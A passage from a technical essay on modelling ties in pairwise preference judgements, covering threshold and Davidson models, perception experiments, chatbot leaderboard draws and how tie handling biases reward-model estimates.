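The formula can use the same δ for every pair, even though Weber found that the just-noticeable difference grows with the starting amount, because the theorem lets the theorist choose the utility scale. If a person needs more extra sugar to notice a change in a sweet cup than in a bitter one, the theorist can compress the sweet end of the scale until the same δ fits every cup.

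### Chaining ties

Inferring ties from other ties can hide real preferences. If annotators tie reply 1 with reply 2 and reply 2 with reply 3, a developer might record a tie between 1 and 3 to avoid paying for another comparison. Applied to Luce's cups, this shortcut puts all 401 into one group and erases the preference for one cube over five. Each tie allows a score gap of up to one threshold, and the gaps can add up. With a threshold of 1, a chain of three ties can join two replies whose scores differ by 3, and under the Bradley–Terry model the better of those two would win 95% of the time.

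Sorting options into tied groups causes a related problem. Suppose replies A to E have scores of 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the threshold is again 1. One method works down from the best reply and starts a new group whenever the gap from the group's first member exceeds 1. This gives A and B, then C and D, then E. Working up from the worst reply by the same rule gives E and D, then C and B, then A. B and C tie when an annotator compares them, but the first method puts B in a higher group. The boundaries can be just as arbitrary when a leaderboard groups closely matched chatbots into tiers.

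Comparisons with other options can still show which of two tied options is better. The coffee drinker calls cups A and B a tie, but prefers A to C and calls B and C a tie. A's lead over C is therefore larger than B's, so A must be better than B. Davidson and Marschak's check for a suspected tie similarly uses a third option.

Real answers show intransitive ties too. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reports a tasting experiment in which graduate students at the University of Florida compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi two at a time. For each pair, they could call the first drink much better, better, the same, worse or much worse. The published table lists 61 sets of three answers, six of which include at least two ties. If indifference were transitive, all six students would have tied the remaining pair too, but only one did. The other five called one of the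 drinks in that pair better, but not "much better", as one would expect if their two ties had hidden small differences.

However, a fixed threshold cannot explain the whole table. It implies that anyone who prefers one drink to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. But ten students declared a tie between the first and third, and three preferred the third to the first, so their preferences were circular. Some of these answers probably contain random error, which may also account for some of the five intransitive ties.

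An annotator can have circular preferences without making a mistake, because people can apply a threshold to one quality at a time. Suppose an annotator picks the more accurate of two replies if their accuracy scores differ by more than one point, and the warmer one otherwise. Reply X scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, Y scores 2 and 2, and Z scores 1 and 3. The annotator picks Y over X and Z over Y, both times for warmth. But X is two points more accurate than Z, so the annotator picks X over Z. The annotator applies the same rule each time, yet no single score per reply can reproduce these choices, with or without a threshold.

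### Adding noise to the threshold

A fixed threshold predicts that a person who ties a pair once will tie it every time. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper published a model that drops this prediction. As in a random utility model, the person perceives Δ plus a random error ε on each occasion. The person picks the first response if this perceived difference is above a threshold τ, picks the second if it is below −τ, and otherwise declares a tie. Suppose ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which the probability that ε exceeds any value x is 1/(1 + e^x). The first response wins when ε is larger than τ − Δ, so

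P(1 beats 2) = 1/(1 + e^(τ − Δ)) = 1/(1 + θe^(−Δ)), where θ = e^τ.

The threshold therefore equals ln θ, where θ is the tie parameter. Swapping the two responses gives P(2 beats 1) = 1/(1 + θe^Δ), and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

If θ = 2, the threshold is 0.69. When Δ = 0, each response wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and a tie also has probability 1/3. When Δ = 1, the first response wins with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 0.368) = 0.576, the second wins with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 2.718) = 0.155, and a tie has the remaining probability of 0.269.

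When Δ equals ln θ, the better response wins exactly half the time, so the threshold ln θ is Weber's just-noticeable difference under the usual 50% definition. For example, at θ = 2 and Δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the better response wins 50% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 20%.

Adding noise also makes the constant threshold a stronger assumption. In a semiorder, the theorist can stretch or compress the utility scale to make the threshold constant, but in Rao and Kupper's model the win and loss rates fix the scale. The model will therefore fit badly if people need a larger Δ to notice a difference in some pairs than in others.

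The same approach works for scales with more than three answers, which have several thresholds. Agresti fitted such a model to a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Under the estimated thresholds, a secretary would report no preference when the perceived difference was below 0.37, a mild preference from 0.37 to 0.83, a moderate one from 0.83 to 2.40, and a strong one above 2.40. "Moderate" covers more than three times as much of the scale as "mild", so treating the seven answers as equal steps would misrepresent them. For two equally good ribbons, the model predicts that 18% of answers would be "no preference". For the best and worst ribbons, it predicts 8%, and 3 of the 30 secretaries answered "no preference".

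### Davidson's alternative

In 1970 Roger Davidson, a statistician rather than the philosopher who worked with Marschak, proposed a model that has no threshold. It treats a tie as a third outcome with a weight of its own. The weights of the two wins are the strengths e^(r₁) and e^(r₂), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the weight of a tie is ν times their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Dividing all three weights by the geometric mean leaves e^(Δ/2), e^(−Δ/2) and ν, so

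P(1 beats 2) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

When ν = 1 and Δ = 1, the weights are 1.65 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0.61 for a loss. Dividing each by their sum, 3.26, gives probabilities of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186. *Paired comparisons with ties*, a note on statistical measurement, gives the rule in a form that is easier to apply to data, in which the probability of a tie is ν times the square root of the product of the win and loss probabilities.

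| Δ | Rao–Kupper (θ = 2): win / tie / loss | Win-to-loss odds | Davidson (ν = 1): win / tie / loss | Win-to-loss odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.576 / 0.269 / 0.155 | 3.7 | 0.507 / 0.307 / 0.186 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.787 / 0.150 / 0.063 | 12.4 | 0.665 / 0.245 / 0.090 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.909 / 0.066 / 0.024 | 37.4 | 0.786 / 0.175 / 0.039 | 20.1 |

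The models agree at Δ = 0 and then diverge. In Davidson's model, the odds of winning against losing are e^(Δ/2) divided by e^(−Δ/2), or e^Δ, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The tie parameter cancels out because the tie option takes the same proportion of wins and losses, about 31% of each at Δ = 1. Davidson's model therefore satisfies a principle that Luce proposed a few years after his coffee-cup example, that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

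Rao and Kupper's model raises these odds. The worse response wins only when the error outweighs Δ, and most of those wins are narrow, so the threshold turns a larger share of them into ties than it does of the better response's wins. At Δ = 1, it converts 42% of the worse response's Bradley–Terry wins but only 21% of the better response's. The odds rise from 2.7 to 3.7, so a developer who discarded the ties and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the rest would estimate Δ as 1.31 rather than 1.

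Davidson's model also predicts many more ties between very unequal responses. At Δ = 6, it predicts a tie 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Rao and Kupper's threshold model. The threshold model therefore seems to better describe annotators who declare ties only because they fail to see small differences. Davidson's may suit annotators who sometimes declare ties for other reasons, such as haste, though it doesn't model haste directly.

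One pair of responses cannot show which model is right, however many people judge it. Suppose the answers are 50% wins, 30% ties and 20% losses. Rao and Kupper's model fits them exactly with θ = 2 and Δ = 0.69, and so does Davidson's with ν = 0.95 and Δ = 0.92. Both fits are exact because each model has two parameters and the shares, which must add up to 100%, contain only two independent numbers. The models' predictions can differ for a further pair. If A beats B at these rates and B beats C at the same rates, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that A and C will tie 22.2% of the time, and Davidson's predicts 24.6%. Telling these predictions apart would take about 2,350 judgements of A against C, even if the first two sets of rates were known exactly.

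*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applied both models to a very large set of votes from Chatbot Arena and found that they needed further adaptation. This suggests that the rate of ties there may depend on more than the gap between two chatbots' scores and one shared parameter.

### "About Equal" in robot learning

Robots can also learn from pairwise comparisons. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies robots that show people two possible trajectories, such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and work out from the answers what the people want. If a person sees too little difference to choose, they can answer "About Equal". The model of the person includes a minimum perceivable difference, δ:

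P(first) = 1/(1 + e^(δ − Δ))

P(About Equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

This is Rao and Kupper's model with θ = e^δ. If δ = 0.69, the factor in brackets is 3, and at Δ = 1 the probability of "About Equal" is 3 × 0.576 × 0.155, or about 0.27, as before.

An "About Equal" answer gives the robot information about the person's preferences. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person values both trajectories the same (Δ = 0) or prefers the first by Δ = 2. With θ = 2, a person would answer "About Equal" 33% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. If the person gives that answer, the probability that Δ = 0 rises from 50% to 0.33/(0.33 + 0.15), or 69%. If the person picks the first trajectory instead, the probability falls to 30%.

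Bıyık's robots also choose their questions, for instance by calculating how much information they can expect from each. A comparison between two identical trajectories gives no information about what the person wants, because Δ is zero whatever the person's goals are. A pair that the person probably finds equal can still be worth asking about if some of the robot's hypotheses imply a tie and others imply a preference.

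These calculations depend on δ. The thesis includes an extension in which each user has a separate, unknown threshold, so the robot has to learn how readily a person declares ties at the same time as it learns what the person wants. A pick is stronger evidence that the trajectories differ when it comes from someone who often declares ties. A user with θ = 1.2 ties equal trajectories only 9% of the time, while a user with θ = 6 ties them 71% of the time. Starting from the same two hypotheses, the probability that Δ = 0 after a pick of the first trajectory is 35% for the first user and 21% for the second.

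### Does one threshold fit everyone?

Liu and colleagues introduced Rao and Kupper's model to reward modelling, using the same threshold θ for every prompt and annotator. Because human preference datasets with ties were scarce, they used tie labels from language models, so their experiments could not show whether human annotators share a threshold. The assumption predates their work. *Bradley-Terry models for paired comparisons incorporating judge variability* points out that the standard models give every judge the same choice probabilities and treat all comparisons as independent.

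A model with one threshold can fit a group's answers well even when it is wrong about everyone in the group. Suppose half of the annotators have θ = 1.5 and half have θ = 3. On pairs with Δ = 0, the first half declare ties 20% of the time and the second half 50%, for an average of 35%. A single θ of about 2.08 reproduces that average. On pairs with Δ = 2, it predicts 15.8% ties, close to the true average of 16.6%, so a researcher looking only at the totals would see little wrong. But the first half declare ties on 8.6% of those pairs, and the second half on 24.6%.

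In the typewriter ribbon data, Agresti's model with shared thresholds fits the totals well (its misfit statistic is 49.8, and a correct model would average about 53). But the published data combine the answers of all 30 secretaries, and the separate answers were no longer available, so the good fit is compatible with either one shared threshold or a different threshold for each secretary.

The cola table keeps each student's answers together. Of the 61 students, 31 declared no ties, 24 declared one, 5 declared two and 1 declared three. If every student were equally likely to tie any pair, the expected numbers would be 31, 24, 6 and 0.5, which are very close to these. But this is weak evidence that the students share a threshold, because each student made only three comparisons. If half of the students had a 10% chance of tying any pair and the other half had a 30% chance, the expected numbers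 would be about 33, 21, 7 and 1, and a sample of this size could easily fail to show the difference.

How often someone declares ties does not directly measure their threshold for noticing a difference. A student who loves Pepsi and dislikes Coke will declare few ties even with a high threshold, because the differences in taste are large for that student. Separating the threshold from the size of the differences requires pairs whose differences are known or can be estimated for each annotator.

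### Data that could separate the thresholds

The simplest design is to give several annotators the same close pairs, with a tie option, and compare how often each declares a tie. When Δ = 0, the probability of a tie in Rao and Kupper's model is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Detecting the difference between θ = 1.5 and θ = 3 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 36 such pairs per annotator. Detecting the difference between θ = 2 and θ = 2.5 takes about 400.

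Nobody knows in advance which pairs have Δ = 0, so researchers have to estimate scores and thresholds together. To make this possible, annotators need to judge both close and clear pairs. The clear pairs help establish whether annotators value the same things, and the close ones show how readily they declare ties. Developers should also assign pairs to annotators at random. If one annotator with a high threshold judges all the maths questions, those labels can't show whether the ties come from the annotator or the questions. Switching the order of the responses also matters, because the model assumes that the first response needs the same lead to win as the second.

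After collecting the data, researchers can fit the model twice, once with a shared threshold and once with a separate threshold for each annotator, and check whether separate thresholds improve the fit by more than chance would. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes this kind of test for scores rather than thresholds. In his example, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and one ranked the first diet last while the other ranked it first. Giving each judge separate scores improved the measure of fit by 8.5, and chance alone would produce an improvement that large only about 1.4% of the time.

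The same calculation works for thresholds. Suppose two annotators each judge 100 pairs with Δ = 0, and one declares 20 ties and the other 50. Allowing separate thresholds improves the fit by 20.3, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test would be misleading if an annotator's answers depended on one another, for instance if a run of ties made the annotator reluctant to declare another. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models that allow for such dependence and for differences between judges, but warns that models with dependence are numerically difficult to use. An annotator's threshold may also shift during the work, which a single threshold per person would not capture.

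Thresholds that vary from prompt to prompt are harder to identify. People may spot a small flaw in a short sum and miss a similar one in a long essay. Most preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt and one judgement of that pair, so a tie could mean that the scores are close or that the difference is hard to see. Asking many people about the same pair gives a win rate and a tie rate, which are just enough to estimate Δ and θ for that prompt but leave nothing to check the model against. Three responses per prompt are better because they form three pairs and give six independent rates. The model needs only two reward differences and one threshold, so three rates remain to test whether the same threshold fits all three pairs.

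Even within one prompt, ties might depend on how good the responses are as well as how far apart they are. An annotator might call two excellent answers equal but look for a difference between two poor ones, or the reverse. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't allow for this, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves Δ unchanged. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes this restriction for games, sports and other contests. Testing for this effect in annotators would require the same people to judge pairs of good responses and pairs of poor ones with similar reward differences.

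## What people do when offered a tie

In threshold models, a person declares a tie when they perceive too little difference to choose. Testing this requires items whose true difference is known, and people who judge the same items several times, both with and without the option to declare a tie. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) reports such an experiment with lines on a screen.

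### Lines of almost equal length

The analysis covers 113 subjects, each of whom judged twelve pairs of lines. One line in each pair was 240 pixels long (about 11 cm), and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Subjects saw one line at a time and could click back and forth freely. In one version of the task, they had to pick a line. In the other, they could also declare indifference, in which case the computer flipped a coin to pick for them. Each subject judged every pair five times in each version, for a total of 120 judgements, and the two versions alternated in blocks of 20.

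Duffy and Smith told subjects that one line was always longer. At the end, they drew one judgement from each version and paid a third of a dollar for every pixel above 210 in the line the subject had ended up with. The longer line was always worth $10, while the shorter line was worth $9.67 in the closest pair and nothing in the widest.

| Length difference | Forced choice: picked the longer line | Tie option: longer / indifferent / shorter |
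|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 49.7% | 45.8% / 18.6% / 35.6% |
| 4 pixels | 65.7% | 54.3% / 18.1% / 27.6% |
| 9 pixels | 80.4% | 69.7% / 13.8% / 16.5% |
| 15 pixels | 91.0% | 85.0% / 9.0% / 6.0% |
| 30 pixels | 98.6% | 96.8% / 2.1% / 1.1% |

When subjects had to choose in the pair of lines closest in length, they picked the longer line 281 times and the shorter one 284 times. By the choice-frequency criterion, this is almost an exact tie. Yet when the same subjects could declare indifference, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials. Of the 113 subjects, only one declared indifference all five times for this pair, and 55 never did.

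The subjects also differed in how readily they declared indifference. If each had had an 18.6% chance of doing so on every trial of the closest pair, about 40 subjects would never have declared indifference for that pair, and about 5 would have done so three or more times. In fact, 55 never did, and 13 did so three or more times. Across all twelve pairs, 21 subjects never declared indifference.

The answers were far less consistent than a semiorder's fixed threshold would allow. In 518 cases, a subject declared indifference at least once for a pair, but the subject did so on all five trials in only three of those cases. The models that add noise to the judgement do better. Subjects declared 97 ties in the three widest pairs. Rao and Kupper's model, which I fitted to the nine closest pairs, predicts about 70, and Davidson's predicts about 100.

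 The extra ties at wide gaps suggest that subjects sometimes declared indifference for reasons other than failing to see a difference.

A 50% choice frequency and a declared tie are therefore different observations, even for the same people and lines. The 49.7% figure pools all the subjects, and each made only five forced choices, far too few to show that any one person was equally likely to choose either line. A subject who always clicked left would also have picked the longer line about half the time, because it appeared on a random side. But these limitations don't explain why so few people took the coin flip.

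The incentives may partly explain why subjects didn't declare indifference more often. They knew that one line was longer, and a guess paid at least as well on average as a coin flip, so they had no financial reason to declare indifference. Duffy and Smith add that subjects may have randomised by varying their own picks, which would make indifference look rarer than it was. Indifference could also look more common than it was if some subjects preferred a coin with known odds to their own uncertain eyesight.

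### Who declares ties, and how long they take

Subjects in Duffy and Smith's experiment do not appear to have declared ties to save effort, since they took about 6% longer to declare indifference than to pick the wrong line, after allowing for differences between subjects and between pairs. The gap was almost zero at the start of the session but grew to about 11% by the end. Subjects also clicked back and forth between the lines more often before declaring indifference.

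Subjects picked the longer line less and less often over the 120 trials in both versions of the task. The rate of declared indifference showed no trend, so the decline in accuracy reflected an increase in wrong picks.

Subjects' attitudes to chance did affect how often they declared ties. After the line task, subjects made nine choices between a certain $5 and a gamble for $10, with the chance of winning rising from 10% to 90%. Subjects who kept choosing the certain $5 for longer had declared indifference more often, by a little under one percentage point for each extra choice. Subjects who thought the computer's coin tended to favour other people also declared more ties. Two people who see the lines equally well may therefore declare ties at different rates, which would appear as a difference in perception in a model that estimates one threshold per person.

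These results apply only partly to judgements of text. Duffy and Smith paid people for finding the right answer, and the lines differed in only one respect. Two chatbot replies can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and they may really be equally good. Annotators also often earn the same whatever they answer. Checking a line again takes one click, but rereading two long replies can take minutes, so annotators are probably more tempted to declare a tie and move on. The 18.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often they would declare ties. The inconsistency is more likely to carry over, because texts give people more ways to change their minds between readings.

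### Hearing a difference and having a preference

Anyone who sees a difference between two lines also knows which one to pick, but a person can hear a difference between two recordings and have no preference. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, measured both whether people heard a difference and whether they had a preference. They ran 45 four-second clips through four programs that remove background noise from speech, then compared the outputs with one another and with clean recordings of the same speech.

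Ninety-two volunteers did two tasks online. In the first, called a triangle test, they heard three versions of a clip, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out, guessing if necessary. In the second, they heard two versions and chose the one they preferred for everyday listening, or answered "no preference". Listeners found the odd one out in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%, and stated a preference in 68%.

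Jepsen and Jensen describe the second figure as slightly lower than the first, but the two are on different scales. Someone who hears no difference at all will still find the odd one out a third of the time. If listeners hear the difference in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, then

share correct = d + (1 − d)/3, so d = (0.70 − 0.33)/0.67 ≈ 0.55.

By this estimate, listeners heard a difference in about 55% of trials but stated a preference in 68%. Some may have stated preferences between recordings they couldn't tell apart, even though they had the option not to. However, the triangle test requires people to remember three clips, so they may miss differences they would notice between two. The correction also assumes that a listener either hears a difference fully or guesses at random.

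Listeners gave the most "no preference" answers to a different pair of programs from the one they found hardest to tell apart. They found the odd one out least often, 56% of the time, when comparing MambAttention and MeanFlowSE. They stated a preference least often, 51% of the time, between MeanFlowSE and a third program, StoRM. Each pair had its own set of clips, which limits the comparison. The share of correct answers, averaged over the pairs, also varied widely by clip, from 34% (chance) for one to 100% for another.

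### Ranking with and without ties

People who would have chosen a tie do not always pick a winner when the tie option is removed. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of collecting judgements, all with an "I don't know" option. Its 360 participants either improved summaries of news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. A program proposed new versions in response to each judgement, for up to 20 rounds, and participants could stop after the fourth round if satisfied. Each participant used one interface, with 30 people per interface in each task.

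Two of the interfaces had people rank several versions at once, but only one of them allowed ties. In the summary task, people who could not declare ties used "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could, though with so few participants the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 18. The evidence from the photo task was weaker. Some participants apparently used "I don't know" when they would otherwise have declared a tie. If a dataset allows neither answer, these judgements have to be recorded as wins for one version.

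Allowing ties made no significant difference to how long people took, how many rounds they needed or how satisfied they were. This is some evidence that a tie option does not save people effort, although with groups of 30, a real difference could have gone undetected.

Participants also declared more ties when ranking a list than when comparing two versions. This may not mean they were more willing to declare ties, because Ou and colleagues counted every pair that a participant ranked equally, and a longer list contains more pairs. The study also cannot show whether ties help the program find better summaries, because the program discarded them.

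### Where tied answers go in AI datasets

Developers have offered ties in different ways, and the wording of the instructions affects how many ties they get. Christiano and colleagues told people to click "tie" if two clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. They also asked people to use "can't tell" as little as possible.

The instructions for some tasks included tiebreakers. People judging a one-legged hopping robot were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if the distances were about equal, the one in which it was higher off the ground. An annotator who follows this rule will report a preference between clips they would otherwise have called a tie. For a pendulum that should stay upright, people were told to expect many ties because it would often have fallen over in both clips.

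The researchers also trained some systems on answers from a program with access to the true scores. In Atari games, the program often returned a tie because neither clip contained any points, though ties never made up a large majority of its answers. The researchers wrote that ties still gave the reward model useful information as long as they were not too common.

Meta's researchers used forced choice to collect preferences for the chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators picked one of two responses and then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The last label doesn't distinguish annotators who were unsure from those who were certain that the difference was negligible. The researchers kept these pairs, each with a winner, among about 1.4 million comparisons, whereas Bai and colleagues had dropped the weakest preferences from Anthropic's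 data. For the stronger labels, Meta's researchers adjusted the loss to favour a wider gap in scores. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for pairs marked "negligibly better/unsure".

Annotators' choices in this category were hard to predict. On comparisons held back from training, the helpfulness reward model agreed with 80.7% of the choices marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure". On the safety data, the safety reward model agreed with 94.3% and 55.3% of the corresponding choices. Both lower figures are close to the 54.4% agreement that Wang and colleagues found for near-zero pairs in Anthropic's data.

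The share of comparisons marked "negligibly better/unsure" also rose sharply during the project. Meta collected the data in 14 weekly batches and used its newest models to write the responses. The researchers attributed the rise to annotators having to choose between two equally good responses. How a developer handles near-ties therefore matters more as its models improve.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can declare a tie or answer that both responses are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of the votes it studied were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". It interprets a "both are bad" vote as meaning that neither answer met the voter's standard. This standard is different from an indifference threshold, because a voter can reject both answers and still clearly prefer one, such as an answer with one serious error over an answer with five.

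Many analyses then convert these ties into wins or discard them. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) stores each tie as one win for each side, much as Christiano and colleagues count it as half a win for each. Lee discarded ties. If A wins 30 votes, B wins 10 and 60 are ties, discarding the ties gives A a 75% share, while counting each as half a win gives A 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to reward differences of 1.10 and 0.41.

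### What a draw in the arena means

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good. The Elo system, which comes from chess, predicts each side's score from their ratings and then adjusts the ratings according to the result. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and a chatbot rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. If they draw, it has scored 0.14 less than expected. With a typical step size of 32, it loses about 4.5 points and its opponent gains the same amount.

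Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether these adjustments improve the ratings. They used about 160,000 votes from three arena datasets, covering text chatbots, search tools and models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each system once with updates after draws and once without, and predicted the draws in both cases.

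Ignoring draws raised prediction accuracy by between 0.5% and 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so using less data alone does not explain the improvement.

To see what draws had in common, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, score 3,000 user requests for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for requests with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made hardly any difference, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. They concluded that draws mostly result from the request, and that most do not show that the chatbots are equally good.

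Ties could follow Davidson's model closely and still show little relation to the ratings. Under the model with ν = 1, a reward difference of 1, equivalent to about 174 Elo points, makes a tie only 8% less likely than between equally strong chatbots. A weak effect like this can easily appear in one analysis and not in another, which may be why Lee found ties concentrated among closely matched chatbots while Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship.

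A draw can also be a correct judgement of two responses while revealing little about the chatbots that wrote them. If a user asks for the capital of France and both chatbots answer "Paris", the responses are equally good, and they probably would have been even if one chatbot were much better than the other. Someone compiling a leaderboard could reasonably ignore that vote, but there is good reason to keep it when training a reward model, which scores responses and should give these two almost the same score.

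Ties can still improve predictions when a model handles them separately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes and added four to six parameters to the Bradley–Terry model to account for related chatbots, such as two versions of the same one. The new model predicted held-out votes better than the old one, mostly because it modelled ties, but the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

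### Should annotators be able to declare a tie?

Researchers who study taste and hearing have long argued about whether to offer a tie. Jepsen and Jensen note that the international standard for paired comparisons in sensory testing excludes a "no preference" answer, and that the effects of offering one are still debated. They included one because it separates recordings that people find equivalent from recordings that people disagree about, and because earlier studies had found that it tends to give more precise results.

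The main argument for a tie option is that it reduces guessing, and Duffy and Smith's data support this. When subjects had to choose, they picked the longer line 76.2% of the time. When they could declare indifference, 79.3% of their remaining picks were correct, and accuracy was higher in all twelve pairs. Part of this improvement may have occurred because less accurate subjects seem to have declared more ties and so contributed fewer picks.

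The argument for forced choice is that people who declare a tie may still have a slight preference, or may perceive more than they realise. The same data allow a rough estimate of how much information is lost, if we assume that offering indifference removed some picks and left the others unchanged. In the six closest pairs, subjects declared 558 ties and made 258 fewer correct picks than when they had to choose, so the picks that ties replaced would have been right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. In the six widest pairs, 284 ties replaced 201 correct picks, or 71%. These percentages have margins of error of 15 to 20 points, but they suggest that ties removed mostly guesses when the lines were close and some real information when they were further apart.

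Critics of tie options also worry that annotators will use them to avoid effort. The response times in the line experiment count against this, but those subjects were paid for accuracy. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to skim both responses and declare a tie. Forced choice doesn't remove the incentive to skim, because the annotator can still click on either response. It also makes skimming harder to detect, since a hasty pick looks like any other win, while an unusually high rate of ties would stand out.

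For training data, the stronger case is for letting annotators declare ties and keeping those answers. The results from *Llama 2* suggest that a forced pick between two nearly identical responses carries little information. A developer who also wants to capture weak preferences can ask annotators who declare a tie which response they would pick if they had to. This would add a second question to about one comparison in eight if ties were as common as in the line experiment, and to about one in three at the rates in the arena. The developer could then check whether these follow-up picks agree with other annotators' choices more often than chance, and treat them as ties if they don't.

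## What training does with ties

When a comparison is recorded as a tie, a developer can pick a winner, drop the pair, count half a win for each response, or fit a model in which a tie is a third outcome. The choice affects the reward difference that training recovers, and collecting more data doesn't remove the effect.

### One pair, several estimates

Suppose many annotators compare two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, and their judgements follow Rao and Kupper's threshold model with θ = 2. The better response then wins 57.6% of the judgements and loses 15.5%, and the other 26.9% are ties.

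If annotators must pick a winner and settle each tie with a coin flip, the better response gains half of the ties and wins 71.0% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model converts this to a score difference of ln(0.710/0.290) = 0.90. Recording each tie as half a win for each response gives the same estimate, but more precisely, because coin flips add random variation. With 100 judgements, the standard error is 0.22 for coin flips and 0.18 for half-wins. Coin flips would take about 148 judgements to reach a standard error of 0.18.

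Dropping the ties leaves 57.6 wins for every 15.5 losses, which gives an estimate of 1.31 when the true value is 1. The standard error rises to 0.29 because fewer judgements remain. Fitting Rao and Kupper's own model recovers the true value.

Dropping ties doesn't bias the estimated reward difference between two responses if annotators follow Davidson's model, in which ties reduce the probabilities of a win and a loss by the same proportion. If the model's tie parameter ν is 1 and the true difference is 1, dropping ties leaves the estimate at 1, while counting each tie as half a win and half a loss lowers it to 0.66.

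| Treatment of ties | Estimate if annotators follow Rao–Kupper (θ = 2) | Estimate if they follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip winner | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Half a win each | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Drop | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Fit Rao and Kupper's model | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Fit Davidson's model | 1.31 | 1.00 |

A tie model therefore helps only if it resembles how annotators produce ties. The wrong model can distort the estimate more than resolving ties by coin flip does.

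These errors affect how far the language model moves during training. In the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem, a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(Δ/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.5, the true difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, while an estimate of 0.90 multiplies them by 6.0 and an estimate of 1.31 by 13.7. A developer who tunes β by trial and error can offset an error that affects every pair in the same proportion, but it is harder to do this for errors that vary between kinds of prompt.

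### How much forced choice shrinks a difference

Liu, Ge and Zhu derived a general formula for the coin-flip case. They assume that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and guess evenly whenever they would have declared a tie. The first response then wins with probability

q₁ = P(1 beats 2) + ½ P(tie),

and the second wins with probability q₂ = P(2 beats 1) + ½ P(tie). With enough data, a Bradley–Terry model learns the difference Δ̂ for which e^(Δ̂) = q₁/q₂. Writing a for e^Δ, the tie model's probabilities are

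P(1 beats 2) = a/(a + θ)

P(2 beats 1) = 1/(1 + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)a / [(a + θ)(1 + θa)].

Putting everything over the common denominator and cancelling it gives

q₁/q₂ = a × (2θa + 1 + θ²) / [(1 + θ²)a + 2θ].

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a, and then taking logarithms, gives their result:

Δ̂ = Δ + ln [(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

For θ = 2 and Δ = 1, the fraction is 5.84/6.47, its logarithm is −0.10, and Δ̂ is 0.90, as before.

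The logarithm is the bias, which is zero when Δ = 0 and otherwise has the opposite sign to Δ, so forced choice makes differences look smaller. As Δ grows, e^(−Δ) approaches zero and the fraction approaches 2θ/(1 + θ²). The size of the bias is therefore at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10. Dropping ties makes differences look larger, by at most ln θ, which is 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 for the same values of θ.

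(The paper's first statement of the Bradley–Terry formula contains a misprint. It has σ(−Δ) where σ(Δ) is meant, with σ(x) standing for 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Taken literally, it would give the better response a 27% chance of winning at Δ = 1 instead of 73%.)

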